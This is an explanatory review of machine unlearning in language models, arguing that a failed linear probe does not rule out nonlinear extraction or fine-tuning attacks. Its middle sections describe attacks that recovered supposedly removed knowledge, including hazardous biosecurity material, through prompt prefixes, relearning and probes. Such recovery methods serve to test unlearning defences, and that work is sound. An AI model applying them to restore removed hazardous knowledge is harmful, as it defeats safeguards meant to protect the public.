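# Whether a failed linear probe rules out nonlinear extraction and fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models

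## Unlearning, probes and the question

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. In a large language model, that part may be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or laboratory know-how for making a pathogen more dangerous. Deleting the relevant documents and retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this is too expensive at the scale of current models. Unlearning methods mostly adjust the trained model's weights instead. The model then has to be tested to find out whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

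One common check for unlearning trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's activations. If the probe picks out right answers no better than chance, researchers often count the knowledge as removed. It is much less clear whether that result also rules out recovering the knowledge through nonlinear extraction or fine-tuning.

### What the model should forget

The usual formulation divides the data into a forget set, which holds the data or facts that the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines the goal in terms of retraining. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $D$ the full training data, so that $A(D)$ is the original model. Running the same procedure on $D_r$, the data left after removing the forget set $D_f$, produces the retrained reference $A(D_r)$, which was never trained on the forget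 set. An unlearned model should come close to $A(D_r)$ without the second training run.

Almost nobody can build a retrained reference model for real pretraining data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned models on all the profiles, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors exist nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining ones is a true retrained reference, and making it takes only a short training run. Maini and colleagues judged none of their four baseline unlearning methods effective by that standard.

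Most targets are less clearly defined. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish removing the influence of particular data, which matters for intellectual property, from removing a capability, which matters for safety. When the target is a capability, the forget set is only a sample of what the model should lose. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) add in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the model should retain every fact disjoint from the target, so choosing what to keep also determines what to forget. A model may also lose a fact in one wording and keep it in another, so *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, splits the forget and retain sets into training and test parts.

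Some reasons for unlearning demand more than others. Privacy law gives some people a right to have their data erased, and Maini and colleagues imagine a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Copyright holders object to models that reproduce their text. Hazardous knowledge is the most demanding case, especially in models whose weights are public. A company that hosts a model can put filters around it, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters, inspect every internal vector and train the model further, so a claim of removal has to hold under all of these conditions.

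*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main benchmark for hazardous knowledge, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. To remove biosecurity knowledge, Li and colleagues trained on relevant research papers, not on the questions, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

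A handful of unlearning methods account for most of the evidence on probes:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model gives its text a lower probability.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers that probability, but uses a reference model to limit how far the parameters move.
- Refusal tuning (IDK) trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with some form of "I don't know".
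- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, pushes hidden states on forget-set text toward a random direction and holds them in place on retain-set text.
- Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to write about the erased subject as someone ignorant of it would.

The retain set matters because it is easy to make a model forget something by damaging the model as a whole. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, applied several of these methods to Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and measured perplexity on unrelated text, where a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity rose from 191 before unlearning to 491 with NPO and to more than 10,000 with gradient ascent. A model with perplexity that high will fail any quiz, including one on material that was not targeted for unlearning.

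### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it computes one vector for each token position, and this vector is the hidden state, or activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector from the layer below. It adds to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell$$

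Here $F_\ell$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$, computed from this position and the ones before it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the model turns its final value into a score for every possible next token. Hidden states depend on the input, so the same weights give different vectors for a question in English and for that question in Hindi.

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which must take their readings without affecting it. For a yes-or-no label the probe is

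$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Geometrically, $w$ picks out one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe asks how far along that direction a given state lies. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

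To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position, and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, leaving the language model frozen. Alain and Bengio point out that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If a properly fitted linear probe fails, poor optimisation is rarely the reason, but too few examples or the wrong layer may well be.

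The relevant score is the probe's accuracy on questions it was not trained on. Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe at each layer on half of their biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half, so it could not score well by memorising answers. The probe can learn from the training half how the model represents an option as correct, but this helps on new questions only if the model still represents which option is correct.

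Chance accuracy depends on the number of classes and how balanced they are. Blind guessing averages 25% with four equally common options and 50% with two. If one class is more common, the baseline is the score from always naming that class. Scores also vary around the baseline because the test is finite. On 600 four-option questions, guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so guessing could easily produce 27% but probably not 32%.

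Choosing the best of several probes raises the chance baseline further. Rupa and Andy took the highest accuracy over five depths of Pythia-70M and let each probe flip its sign if that improved accuracy. When they repeated this with shuffled labels, which leave no real signal to find, the 95th percentile was 0.929. A reader who assumed a baseline of 0.5 would have mistaken chance results for evidence that the model retained the information.

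A probe may do better than guessing even on a model that lacks the knowledge, so guessing accuracy may be the wrong baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights. An untrained network still passes on features of its input, and a probe can use them. Fitting the same probe to the retrained reference model, which never had the knowledge, gives a baseline that accounts for this.

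### Outputs, activations and weights

Researchers look for leftover knowledge in three places, and each needs its own kind of test.

Questions and prompts test a model's outputs. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, states the usual criterion that an unlearned model should match random guessing on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material. Inspecting the scores a model gives each answer letter also tests outputs, but it catches models that garble their replies. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that an RMU model gave only 40% of its answers in the requested format.

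Probes test a model's activations, which can hold information that its outputs don't reveal. Rupa and Andy give an unusually clean demonstration. They took a small transformer that had memorised some secret sentences and trained it to imitate a teacher model that had never memorised them. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.00003, and the student predicted other text almost exactly as well as the teacher did. A probe for memorised material still scored 0.922 on the student, compared with 0.661 at the teacher's best layer. The student's hidden states therefore still differed from the teacher's, even though its outputs suggested it had forgotten the secrets.

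The weights are harder to examine, because nobody knows how to read a fact directly from billions of parameters. The standard test is a fine-tuning attack, also called relearning, which trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the forgotten knowledge returns faster or more fully than new learning would explain. Weights can hold knowledge that a given set of activations does not show, since activations reflect only what the chosen inputs elicit. When Jang and colleagues gave a model unlearned with ELM a set of rephrased biosecurity questions, it answered about 30% correctly. When they put irrelevant Hindi text before the original questions, the same model, with its weights unchanged, answered 57.3% correctly, close to the 66.5% it scored before unlearning, and linear probes became more accurate too. The Hindi text had no comparable effect with RMU.

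Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested one model's outputs, hidden states and response to fine-tuning. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, and by their own output measure its familiarity with the books fell by 77%. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes on its hidden states, which recovered answers to easy two-choice trivia as accurately as probes on the original model. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, and its familiarity returned nearly to that of the original model without this extra training. Some of that gain may be new learning from those sentences.

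### Two inferences from a failed probe

The probe succeeded on the Harry Potter model, so the model failed the test. This is the informative outcome, because a classifier that picks the right answers on held-out facts, and does so better than on a model that never had the knowledge, proves that some information about those facts can be read from the hidden states. The probe's success doesn't necessarily show that the model uses that information when it answers.

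A failed linear probe shows only that this probe could not recover the information at the layers and token positions tested, on the inputs used. Information can be present but hard to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of raw hexadecimal code. The code contains more information than the picture, but a person facing a lion could not decode it in time to run.

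Researchers have often read more into low scores than that. Belinkov quotes one group for whom "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". A second group he quotes first drew the same conclusion, then weakened it in a parenthesis to say that the property is not encoded in a useful way. Only the weaker claim is defensible, and it does not specify what the property would be useful to. A property that is useless to a linear classifier may be useful to a neural network, including the later layers of the model itself.

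The best-known null result for linear probes in unlearning comes from RMU. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. Li and colleagues' linear probes did only slightly better than random at every layer. Jang and colleagues later fitted their own probes to an RMU model and also recovered nothing meaningful, so there is little reason to doubt the observation. Li and colleagues worded their main claim carefully, saying that RMU makes the knowledge "unrecoverable with linear probes". Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same result and a failed prompt attack as evidence that the method is robust, which readers can easily take to mean more than the experiment shows.

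A failed linear probe does not establish that a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier, would also fail to recover the knowledge from the same hidden states. Nor does it establish that fine-tuning cannot bring the knowledge back, which is a claim about the weights rather than the activations. Either conclusion can be wrong while the other is right. A fact might be unrecoverable from the hidden states by any classifier while the weights still store what is needed to rebuild it. An unlearning method might also scramble the weights thoroughly yet leave a nonlinear trace in the activations that is of little help to an attacker. Even linear guardedness, the strict condition under which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, applies only to linear predictors on one set of vectors.

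A failed linear probe rules out neither nonlinear extraction nor fine-tuning attacks on an unlearned model. It only limits what linear classifiers can extract from the hidden states they were fitted to. A nonlinear classifier may still succeed on the same hidden states, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them.

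## What a failed linear probe proves

Suppose the best possible linear probe, fitted to an unlearned model's hidden states with unlimited labelled examples, does no better than a constant guess. This is the strongest null result linear probing can give. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that it establishes only that the hidden states have the same average in every class, so the classes may still differ in any other way.

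### The linear guardedness theorem

Here $X$ is the hidden state and $Z$ is the label, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. A linear predictor computes a score $w \cdot X + b$, and a loss function assigns a penalty based on the score and the true label. The theorem covers convex losses, for which the penalty at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression are convex, but a loss that counts mistakes is not.

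The label is linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss the researcher picks. Belrose and colleagues showed that this holds exactly when the class means coincide:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i$$

The proof that equal means imply guardedness takes one step. Let $m$ be the shared mean. Jensen's inequality states that, for a convex loss, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at that class's average score. Every class has the average score $w \cdot m + b$, so

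$$\mathbb{E}[L(w \cdot X + b,\, Z)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[L(w \cdot m + b,\, Z)]$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs the same number. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

The converse needs only logistic regression. The best constant predictor outputs $p = P(Z=1)$ for every input and has $w = 0$. At that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to $w$ is

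$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1]\big)$$

If the class means differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small change to $w$ in the opposite direction lowers the loss, so the constant predictor can be optimal only if the means are equal. A true null for logistic regression therefore also holds for every other convex loss, and a researcher who found one would learn nothing more from a linear support vector machine.

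Equal means are in turn equivalent to zero covariance between the hidden state and the label, because for each component $X_j$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Z) = P(Z=1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)$$

Covariance measures only linear association. The spread of each class, its shape and the way its components vary together can all carry information about the label without affecting the covariance between the representation and the label.

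### Erasers that force a null

Researchers can edit hidden states to satisfy the condition, using methods developed to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. These methods produce the cleanest null results available for linear probes.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it used, and repeats on what remains until a linear classifier can no longer recover the information. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

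INLP removes more dimensions than it has to. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss, and the other tries to maximise it by choosing a projection that removes at most $k$ dimensions. The paper's method, R-LACE, solves this game approximately for classification. For linear regression with a single target, the paper gives an exact solution, which is to remove one direction, the covariance between the inputs and the target. INLP starts by removing the direction of the best-fitting regression weights, which is generally different, so it may need many more rounds.

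LEACE removes the covariance directly. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the directions correlated with the label, and undoes the rescaling. No other affine edit achieves guardedness with a smaller mean squared change. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still beat the majority baseline. A simpler, related method does nearly as well on word vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows that one projection, along the difference between the class means, matches the linear guarding of INLP's 35.

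None of these tools is an unlearning method in the sense used for language models, because they edit vectors and leave the weights that produced them unchanged. Unlearning methods such as RMU change the weights, and their training doesn't force the class means to be equal. LEACE makes the means equal by construction on the data it was fitted to, whereas a failed probe on an unlearned model is evidence that they are close.

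### Four points that a linear probe cannot read

The exclusive-or (XOR) pattern is the smallest example of a guarded label that the hidden state fully determines. It has four equally common hidden states, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and a state has the label 1 when its two coordinates have the same sign.

| Hidden state $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label | Linear score $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | Threshold at zero | $\lvert x_1 + x_2 \rvert$ |
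|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | right | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | right | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | right | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | wrong | 2 |

Both classes have the mean $(0, 0)$, so logistic regression learns $w = 0$ and assigns every state a probability of 0.5. Its loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The theorem implies that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss.

A linear threshold can still classify three of the four states correctly. The one in the table predicts label 1 only when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. Used as a logistic probe, the same score has a loss of 0.997, well above the constant guess's 0.693, because the one mistake lies three times as far from the threshold as each correct answer. Smaller weights reduce the penalty for the mistake, but they also reduce the gain from the other three states, and the total loss never falls below 0.693. Guardedness thus limits a linear classifier's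 loss but still allows 75% accuracy. *Null It Out* defines guardedness by accuracy and requires that no linear classifier beat the majority class, so these four points would not count as guarded under its definition.

On the same data, cross-validation that holds out one point at a time gives an accuracy of 0%, because any line that classifies the other three points correctly must get the held-out point wrong.

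A two-layer network has no trouble with any of this. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so two of them compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = \lvert x_1 + x_2 \rvert$$

which is 2 for one class and 0 for the other. A threshold at 1 then gets all four right.

The pattern matters for language models because their output layer is more than a linear probe. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether a classifier trained for some other task on guarded vectors could leak the guarded label through its predictions. A classifier with two output classes cannot, at least within the simplified family their proof covers, but one with more classes can. For example, a four-class softmax can identify which quadrant an XOR point lies in, which determines its label. They tested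 this on BERT representations of short biographies, after using R-LACE to bring linear gender classifiers to within two percentage points of the majority baseline. Softmax classifiers trained to leak gender recovered it completely with four to eight classes. A language model's final layer is also a softmax, with one class for every token in its vocabulary, although earlier work had argued that this layer could not use a linearly erased concept because it is linear.

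Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, built an XOR feature into an unlearning problem. Every input in their construction contains an easy shortcut to the label and a pair of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, whose product agrees with the label on the retain set and contradicts it on the forget set. Over the full data the two contributions cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set comes to rely on the product instead, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. Their network can represent it as a difference of two squares:

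$$z_1 z_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 + z_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(z_1 - z_2)^2$$

A linear probe on $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't predict the label even in the retain set, but a probe on the two squares, one layer later, predicts it perfectly. Dolgova and colleagues chose this small network so that they could solve its training dynamics. Their example shows that such a feature can arise, but not how often one does in a large model.

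### Equal means and unequal spread

A linear probe also fails when the classes differ only in spread, which doesn't require the rather special arrangement of points that XOR does. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, with variance 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. Because the means are equal, logistic regression again outputs 0.5 everywhere.

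The best one-sided threshold assigns values above about 1.57 to the wide class. It catches only the wide class's right tail, and its accuracy with equally common classes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(1.57) + 1 - \Phi(1.57/3)\big] \approx 0.62$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Putting the threshold on $\lvert x \rvert$ catches both tails and raises accuracy to about 74%. No classifier of any kind can do better on this number, because 1.57 is where the two densities cross.

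Two ReLU units compute $\lvert x \rvert$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each layer of a transformer contains a small neural network with thousands of such units, or smoother versions of them, so the next layer can compute $\lvert x \rvert$ and add it to the residual stream, where a linear probe can read it. The probe failed at the earlier layer even though the model could extract the label one layer later.

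The gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers grows with more dimensions. Suppose ten independent components of the hidden state have this difference in spread. Any linear score is still normal, with the same mean in both classes and three times the standard deviation in one, so the best linear threshold stays at 62% accuracy. A classifier that uses the sum of the ten squared components reaches about 99%.

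### Usable information

Both examples follow from a general fact about information, which is that how much of it can be read depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, which must include those that ignore the input. The usable information that $X$ holds about $Z$ is the amount by which the best allowed predictor can reduce its expected log loss by looking at $X$:

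$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest expected log loss for predicting $Z$ without $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ is the lowest with $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear functions with Gaussian noise, the result is the $R^2$ of linear regression, up to scale. The XOR points carry zero bits about their label when $\mathcal{V}$ is logistic regression, but one bit when $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of two-layer networks.

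Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. The ciphertext has the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Processing the ciphertext can never increase its Shannon information about the plans, but decryption makes much of that information usable. The layers of a language model can also make information more usable, so a linear probe may miss a property at one layer and detect it easily at a later one. Belrose and colleagues suspect that encryption also shows the limit of what any eraser could guarantee. They conjecture that nobody can edit a representation to defeat every nonlinear probe without destroying the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

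The model may also use information that every probe in a study missed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf steered them with function vectors, which induce a task when added to the hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the steering worked even though a two-layer probe and two standard methods of reading a hidden state through the output layer had all failed to decode the answer.

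There is a reasonable case for giving linear probes special weight. Much interpretability research finds that networks represent concepts as directions, and if they always did, a linear probe would miss little. Belrose and colleagues give some support for this. When they erased the linearly readable information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on that information.

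That evidence comes from models that nobody had trained to hide anything, so it is weak grounds for assuming that unlearned models follow the same pattern. Unlearning trains a model further to change how it handles the forget set, and optimisation that reduces a linear trace won't necessarily remove a nonlinear one. Belrose and colleagues warn that a network trained under their own linear erasure method might learn to encode the attribute in completely nonlinear ways.

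### What a null is conditional on

Even among linear readers, a null applies only to the conditions of the test. Changing any of these choices can turn a failed probe into a successful one:

- The classifier class. Logistic regression fails on XOR and on unequal spread, and a network with two hidden units succeeds on both.
- The label. A label can be guarded over a whole dataset and readable within parts of it. If correct answers shift the hidden state one way on virology questions and the opposite way on bacteriology questions, the pooled means coincide while a separate probe for each subject works. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this in chest X-rays: after LEACE had removed the linear trace of chest tubes from the image representations, classifiers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.
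- The layer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a removal procedure that cut a probe's score on one stored bit to about 0.60 at layer 32 of a model, while the same procedure at layer 24 left it between 0.91 and 1.00.
- The token position. A model may work out a fact while reading the name of a virus and carry only part of it to the final token, where many studies place their probe.
- Pooling. Some probes use the average hidden state over all tokens, which forces them to apply the same weights at every position. Signals of opposite sign at two positions cancel, and a signal at one token out of 200 shrinks by a factor of 200.
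- The prompts. As with the Hindi text that Jang and colleagues added, a change of prompt can make linear probes more accurate while the weights stay the same.
- The sample size. With too few examples, the fitting procedure cannot find a direction that exists.
- Regularization. Most probes include a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty pushes $w$ toward zero and the predictions toward a constant, which looks just like a null. With a weak penalty and more dimensions than examples, the probe can fit any labels perfectly and may then fail on new data.

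The choice of score also matters. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* points out that a predictor has perfect accuracy but a loss close to that of guessing if it always gives the correct one of two labels a probability barely above one half. Heavy regularization can produce such a predictor, and a study that reports only the loss would miss its accuracy. But the theorem is about losses, so a study can't rely on it if it reports only accuracy on new questions.

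### Nulls from small samples

The theorem is about the true class means, which an experiment can only estimate from a finite sample. A probe trained on a few dozen examples can miss a strong linear signal entirely.

If a hidden state has 4,096 components, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the means of two classes lie two standard deviations apart, a researcher who knows the right direction can classify 84% of states correctly. A researcher who estimates the direction from the difference between two sample means, with 24 examples in each class, gets mostly noise, because small errors in 4,096 components add up to a vector about nine times as long as the real difference. The expected accuracy on new examples is then about 54%. With 4,800 examples in total, it would be 77%. Real hidden states are less uniform, and a well-regularized probe may do better, but a score of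 54% from 48 examples is clearly weak evidence about whether the class means are equal.

The test set also adds uncertainty. On 48 balanced two-choice examples, a probe must get at least 31 right to make guessing an unlikely explanation, since guessing would score that high about 3% of the time. A probe with a true accuracy of 62% would score below 31 more than half the time. The examples are often not fully independent, either. Rupa and Andy scored each probe on 24 memorised and 24 control variants of one held-out text, and these variants share most of their wording.

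Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples. The bound has one term for the complexity of the predictor class and another for the chance of an unlucky sample. Both typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so tightening the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples. A richer class of probes also needs more examples, so a failed neural-network probe on a small dataset may be even less informative than a failed linear one.

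Small samples also raise the baseline. In a control experiment with 600 examples and 3,584-dimensional hidden states, *The Truth Was Never Gone* reported a 95th percentile of about 0.58 for scores on shuffled labels. Its scores, like those of Rupa and Andy, allowed for reversed predictions. A probe score of 0.57 would not have stood out from chance in that experiment, but that would not have shown that the information was missing.

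Erased representations have the opposite problem. LEACE equalises the class means in the data used to fit it, so a logistic probe fitted and scored on the same data must output a constant. He and colleagues point out that this null result provides no evidence about new data, where the means will differ at least slightly. Scoring the probe on held-out examples measures how well that probe predicts the label there, but they caution that it does not establish guardedness on new data either.

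More data and a stricter protocol reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether a probe could read a state connected with an unchosen option from a language model's activations. The main comparison used 293 pairs from 200 independent families of examples, meeting the sample size fixed in advance, and the model had passed a check that it could do the task. The probe still performed near chance. This could be because the activations did not make the state accessible under those conditions, or because they contained it in a form that the probe could not read.

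## What nonlinear probes recover, and what they learn themselves

After a linear probe fails, the natural next step is to fit a more flexible classifier to the same hidden states. Most researchers choose a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, which can handle both the XOR points and the classes of unequal spread. If the MLP succeeds, the hidden states contained information that the linear probe missed. But an MLP can also learn to work out the label from information about the input that the hidden states preserve, in which case its success is not evidence that the model kept the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

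### Both probes on unlearned networks

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, 2026) fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the same unlearned networks. They studied vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold some of the features of every example and send vectors computed from those features to another party that holds the labels. Anyone who receives these vectors can fit a probe to them. Most of the networks were image classifiers. Unlearning was meant to remove one class, and the probes predicted whether an example belonged to that class. The nonlinear probe was an MLP with 128 hidden units.

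One of the unlearning methods continues training the network on only the retained classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear probe scored 90.2% on the resulting network and the MLP scored 93.5%. The MLP had a similar advantage on a network retrained from scratch without the forgotten class, scoring 86.7% to the linear probe's 83.3%, so its 3.3-point lead on the unlearned network doesn't by itself indicate a nonlinear trace of that class. The unlearned network scored higher than the retrained one by 6.9 points with the linear probe and 6.8 with the MLP, so the MLP revealed nothing more about what the unlearned network had kept.

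With boundary unlearning, a method that shifts the classifier's decision boundary away from the forgotten class, the MLP scored 87.1% and the linear probe 88.1%. The method's lead over the retrained network shrank from 4.8 points with the linear probe to 0.4 with the MLP, mainly because the retrained network's own score was higher with the MLP. The table gives the retrained network's score and each method's lead over it, with the linear probe's figure first and the MLP's second.

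| Dataset | Retrained network (%) | Lead after retain-only training (points) | Lead after boundary unlearning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3, 86.7 | 6.9, 6.8 | 4.8, 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3, 71.6 | 3.4, 9.5 | 5.1, 7.2 |
| ModelNet | 71.6, 65.1 | 5.5, 12.0 | 7.6, 10.9 |
| Brain Tumor | 79.6, 80.4 | 11.5, 8.4 | 9.3, 6.5 |
| COVID-19 | 78.0, 80.8 | 18.2, 15.4 | 16.6, 11.8 |
| Yahoo Answers | 53.6, 54.8 | 7.0, 5.1 | 7.1, 6.2 |

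A nonlinear gain therefore counts only if it exceeds the gain on the retrained reference, and even then it needs checking. On ModelNet, after retain-only training, the unlearned network's lead over the retrained one more than doubled when an MLP replaced the linear probe. Both probes scored 77.1% on the unlearned network, so the whole increase came from the MLP scoring lower than the linear probe on the retrained one. An MLP can reproduce any linear readout, so with enough data and good training it shouldn't score lower than logistic regression. Where it does, it has probably overfitted or trained badly, and its score understates the information in the vectors.

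Neither method in the table produced a linear null, since the linear probe always scored higher than it did on the retrained network. A third method, designed for this federated setting, produced one on six of the seven datasets, where the linear probe scored no higher than on the retrained network. On those six, the MLP probe scored lower than it did on the retrained network, so the richer probe never overturned a linear null in this study. This is weak reassurance, because the method had badly damaged most of the networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the classes it should have kept was 24.1%, compared with 89.7% for the retrained network, and Yu and colleagues attribute the low probe scores to this collapse.

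They also removed a random 5% or 10% of the training examples instead of a whole class. Linear probes then scored about 50% on every model, including the retrained one. Randomly removed photographs look much like the ones that stayed, so the probe had little to distinguish them by. Such a null result can't distinguish good unlearning from bad, which matters for privacy requests, where the forget set is often a few individual records.

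### An unlearned model that matches the reference

A linear probe can also fail to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one when the two still differ in other ways. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found this with SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. They removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, froze the network and trained a new linear layer to name all ten classes. On images of the forgotten class, this probe was right 98.2% of the time with the original network, 45.1% with a retrained one and 46.0% with SCRUB. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 98.1% with SCRUB, so the method had not simply damaged the network. With four other methods that also brought the network's own accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero, the probe was still right 70% to 83% of the time on that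 class.

SCRUB thus passes the comparison with a retrained reference, but it did badly on the paper's other measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far two networks agree on which images are similar. On the forgotten images, retrained networks had an average CKA of 0.800 with one another, compared with 0.517 for SCRUB and 0.580 for the original network before unlearning. On the retained images, SCRUB did not shift the average hidden state in the direction that retraining does. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was −0.280, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, while a separate retrained network scored 0.543. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference networks from different random seeds to see how much retraining varies, and SCRUB fell outside that range on all six of their measures.

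These results establish that SCRUB's hidden states are unlike those of a retrained network, but the difference may not contain information about the forgotten class, since hidden states can differ for unrelated reasons. Fitting the same MLP to both networks' hidden states would test this more directly.

The paper's fine-tuning test is hard to interpret for a similar reason. After further training on five images of the forgotten class, SCRUB recognised more than 90% of that class within 4 to 5 epochs, whereas the retrained networks that reached this level needed 44 to 48. But by then SCRUB's accuracy on all other classes had dropped to zero, and a network that labels every image as the forgotten class would also pass the 90% threshold. The close match under linear probing may not extend to harder problems. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, SCRUB's own outputs were still correct for 67.8%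 of images from the forgotten class.

### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Concept erasure can force a null result from a linear probe. Researchers can also erase a concept against one nonlinear classifier and test whether the protection extends to others.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, ran that experiment with kernels. A kernel is a similarity function that equals an ordinary dot product after both vectors have passed through some fixed expansion. For two coordinates, the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$ corresponds to the six features

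$$1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2$$

The XOR label is the sign of $x_1x_2$, so a linear classifier can predict it perfectly from features that include this product. Other kernels correspond to other feature expansions, some of them infinite.

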